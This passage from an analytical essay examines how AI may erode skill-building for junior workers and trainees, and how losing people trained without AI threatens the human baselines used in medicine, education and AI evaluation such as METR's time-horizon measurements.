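People also build skill in their first jobs, where they do routine work and someone more experienced corrects it. In the United States, young people have been losing ground in the occupations where AI can do the most.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the August 2026 revision of their payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

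Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations, so the number getting practice in those jobs fell by the same proportion. The 19% figure is larger because it is relative to the other occupations, where employment of young workers grew by about 10%. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other group 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

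Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute more of the decline in junior hiring to remote work than to AI. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimate the effects separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimate them together, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often to a level they can't distinguish from zero.

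The effects of remote work and AI use are hard to separate because they tend to affect the same jobs. An accountant can work from home and use a chatbot for much of her work, while a bricklayer can do neither, so comparing the two occupations can't show which change mattered. Researchers need occupations with high exposure to one and low exposure to the other, and a slightly different measure of either can change the answer. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that the study has "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker ones of AI use.

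The timing supports Lambert and Schindler, at least for the start of the decline. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after controlling for exposure to remote work, and it kept widening until mid-2026. The studies also measure different things: one counts young people in jobs, and the other measures the junior share of new hires. Junior hiring has clearly weakened in these occupations, but nobody has established how much of that is due to AI.

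A graduate who doesn't get the job misses the practice whatever the reason. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy. If remote work is the cause, an employer could bring juniors and their mentors back into the same office without changing how it uses AI.

AI companies need people who can judge AI's work, and at least one of them is hiring proportionally fewer beginners. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* describes a report on Anthropic's workforce. The percentages are juniors' share of technical hires. Total technical hiring rose, so the number of juniors hired fell by less than their share did. Still, about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

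Finance.ua, citing Bloomberg, reports that 81% of 500 heads of recruitment surveyed in 13 countries planned to increase entry-level hiring over the next few years. IBM's head of human resources said in February 2026 that the company would triple its hiring of juniors but give them quite different duties, because AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago.

More jobs will not necessarily mean more practice. Yao cites a 2019 study by Beane of trainees in robotic surgery. The expert at the console could do the whole operation, so the trainees' help became less necessary and the approved ways of learning stopped working, even though the trainees had jobs and were in the room. Some of them found other ways to learn.

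### When no comparable group learns without AI

Researchers can estimate how trainees would have done without AI only while similar people still learn without it. Once everyone learns with AI, a low score has too many possible explanations.

Suppose residents in 2035 read 60% of scans correctly without AI, while residents in 2020 read 75% correctly. AI may have displaced the later residents' practice, but the scans may also be harder, the hospital may have cut its teaching hours, or better students may have chosen other specialties. A group of 2035 residents who had trained without AI would have faced the same changes except AI, so comparing the two 2035 groups would isolate its effect.

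People might not notice the fall in skill. Some exams pass a fixed share of candidates. If the best 85% pass every year and everyone's score drops by 15 points, the pass mark drops by 15 points too and 85% still pass. An exam board can avoid this by having experts decide what a competent candidate should be able to do. But once the experts have also trained with AI, they may come to regard the lower scores as normal.

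Researchers could still compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it a little. Among the British undergraduates, 13% mostly used traditional sources and rarely used AI, while 8% did the opposite. Such a comparison can miss harm that both groups share. If students would score 80 without AI, 70 with light use and 60 with heavy use, comparing light and heavy users would show a loss of 10 points, although heavy users had lost 20. Students also choose how much AI they use, so the groups may have differed from the start.

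The remaining non-users are an even weaker comparison group. They made up 5% of the students polled, or about 50 people across all subjects. Students without paid jobs were the most likely to say they had no interest in AI, so non-users probably differ from other students in several ways.

A profession that always works with AI may also lose variety in its judgements. Yao cites experiments by Fügener and colleagues (2021) in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike. People lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, so groups that worked with AI did far worse than groups that worked without it. A hospital that asked five such doctors for a second opinion might get much the same answer from each.

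### Human baselines in AI evaluation

Researchers who test AI systems rely on the same kind of baseline. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, describes each system by its time horizon. A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

To measure an AI system's time horizon, evaluators need to time people on the same tasks. When METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other times are estimates, which can be badly wrong. If tasks labelled as 16 hours actually take people 8, a system that can just manage them has half the horizon that METR reports.

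Paying people to attempt the other 26 tasks would not be prohibitively expensive. If three people attempted each task and every attempt took eight hours, the work would take 624 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR once paid programmers in a different study, that would cost about $94,000, though longer tasks would cost more. Finding skilled people who will work without AI may be harder than paying them.

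METR (2026) describes that problem in its research on whether AI speeds programmers up. In August 2025 it began an experiment with 57 experienced developers and more than 800 of their own tasks. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

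Holding back tasks can greatly distort the result. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours alone. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 tasks are like that, and the other 60 take 2 hours with or without AI. If she submits them all, the average task takes 9.2 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If she holds back the 40, the average is 2 hours in both conditions, and AI appears to save no time. METR estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both margins of error include zero, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

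These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so never-skilling doesn't explain their reluctance. They could have supplied an unassisted baseline, but many preferred not to. If programmers had never learned to work without AI, the baseline would change. Suppose a task takes 4 hours for a programmer trained without AI and 8 hours for one of these newer programmers. If METR used the newer programmer's time as its baseline, an AI that could just manage the task would appear to have a horizon of 8 hours instead of 4. A participant who secretly used a chatbot and finished in 1 hour would make the same AI look worse.

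AI developers also pay annotators, people who label data or judge answers, and many of them could use a chatbot without the developer knowing. Suppose people working alone answer 70% of questions correctly and a chatbot answers 90% correctly. If 40% of annotators paste in the chatbot's answers, the "human" average rises to 78%. A new AI that scores 80% then seems only 2 points better than people, when it is 10 points better than people working alone. The problem is worse if the developer uses the annotators' answers as the answer key, because an AI that repeats the chatbot's mistakes will get credit for them.

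### Ways to keep a baseline

Schools, hospitals and AI developers could preserve a baseline in several ways.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams without AI | What a person can do alone on exam tasks | Supervision and marking | Long projects and everyday conditions |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | Unassisted judgement on real cases | Extra time on each case | How far past AI use has shaped the judgement |
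| Regular work without AI | Unassisted performance of the whole job | Slower work, and the loss of AI's help | Tasks that people avoid doing alone |
| Old records, or people who learned without AI | What people can achieve without AI | Storage, or years of separate training | New equipment and new kinds of case |

Only old records and people who learned without AI can show how well a whole cohort might have done.

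Exams are the most widely used method. The ICPC and the IOI both ban AI in their qualifying rounds and finals. In a poll of undergraduates in Britain, 65% said that their assessment had changed a lot in response to AI. Stephenson and Armstrong report that some institutions now set some assessments that exclude AI and others that require it. They recommend this combination, but the poll doesn't show how many institutions use it. A few students complained that their exams had become harder without any extra support.

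According to Yao, a committee at MIT has suggested a simple version, in which a course could allow unlimited AI on assignments as long as its main assessment prohibits it. The exam would then show who had learned the material. But it might not make students practise, since members of the chess club knew they would play without help and still asked for solutions.

Medical educators have made similar proposals. BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking* describes a December 2025 editorial from the University of Missouri that calls for in-person exams or supervised practical tests without AI, especially for physical examination and talking to patients. The editorial also proposes that students accept, amend or reject a mixture of correct and deliberately flawed AI answers. That exercise tests how well students check AI's work, so it can't replace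 the exam without AI. Tsim and colleagues list measures that American medical institutions have already taken, including a five-step process at Quillen College of Medicine and a four-year curriculum at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine. As they describe them, these measures cover access to AI and teaching about it rather than testing people without it.

Having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the software's would give hospitals much more data than exams do. But a radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year and spends an extra minute on each would need 167 more hours, or about four working weeks. The software could instead hold back its marks on a random 5% of scans until she had entered her own reading. That would take about 8 hours a year and yield 500 unassisted readings, enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about 3 percentage points.

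She might try harder when she saw that the marks were missing, or less hard because she knew they would soon appear. But the method also helps by having her form her own assessment first, so that the AI's output can conflict with it. Yao cites research by Abdel-Karim and colleagues in which physicians reflected more critically when an AI's output conflicted with their own assessment and more shallowly when it agreed.

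Hospitals sometimes get the third kind of baseline without planning to. The four Polish centres used their colonoscopy software only on some days, so researchers could measure how the doctors did without it. Outages can also provide a baseline. In a call-centre study that Yao cites, workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. They had also gained experience in the meantime, which may explain the improvement, but the result does rule out a large loss of speed.

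When AI improves results, scheduling work without it puts patients at greater risk, so a hospital would need to run the software on those cases afterwards. METR's experience shows that staff may also object to working without AI, or quietly save the hardest work for days when it is on, so the hospital would have to assign the cases itself.

### Records and people from before AI

A hospital could keep a set of scans with known answers, together with the readings residents gave in, say, 2020. If the residents of 2035 read the same scans without AI and did worse, the hospital could rule out harder scans as the cause. It would have to keep the set secret, because a trainee or an AI that had already seen the answers would score too well.

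Residents in 2035 might also do worse because the images came from old scanners they had never used. Older radiologists who know both kinds of scanner could help separate the two explanations. If they read old and new images equally well, the age of the images probably isn't the problem. If they find the old ones harder too, the images probably account for part of the residents' deficit.

People who trained without AI will be available for a long time. A radiologist who finished training at 32 in 2022 could work until about 2055. So the fifth premise doesn't describe the next few years, and a profession has time to act. But these experts now use AI too, and if the fall among the Polish endoscopists was real, they may lose some of their unassisted skill. They would need regular work without AI to remain a good standard.

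After that, a profession would have to train new people without AI. A fairly small group would be enough to compare average scores. If trainees' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the profession wants a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point difference, it needs about 36 people in each group. It would have to choose them at random from willing trainees, since people who asked to train without AI might be unusually keen. Repeating this every five or ten years would show whether ordinary trainees were falling behind.

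### If only some evaluators need the skill

One reply is that many people will never acquire the skill, but oversight doesn't require them to. Most people who use a calculator never check it, and most radiologists might likewise safely rely on AI as long as a few independent readers were watching for its errors.

The number of readers needed could be small. Suppose a country's hospitals use AI on 20 million scans a year and want an independent reading of 1% of them. That is 200,000 readings, or full-time work for 20 radiologists who each read 10,000 scans a year. No radiologist is expert in every part of the body, so the country might want five in each of ten specialties, or 50 in total. If each worked for 30 years, the country would have to replace fewer than two a year.

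Fifty people could detect that a new version of the software was worse. They couldn't take over if it failed, since the other 19.8 million scans would still need reading. They also wouldn't catch most individual errors, because they would never see 99% of scans. The reply is therefore much stronger as an argument about approving software than about protecting each patient.

It also leaves open who would pay for the training. An employer that spends years training someone to work without AI bears the whole cost, while every hospital that uses the software benefits from that person's checks on it, and a competitor can hire the trainee afterward. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentorship. Employers evidently still want such workers, but each would prefer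 that someone else train them. A regulator or professional body could spread the cost by requiring every hospital to contribute.

The teachers would have to come from the same small group. Monteith and colleagues report a concern in pathology that, as AI use grows, too few physicians will remain who can advance the field and train the next generation. A group of fifty readers could easily train two successors a year. But if the country later needed 2,000 independent readers, and each reader could train two people over four years, the group would triple every four years and take between 12 and 16 years to reach 2,000, even if every trainee succeeded and went on to teach.
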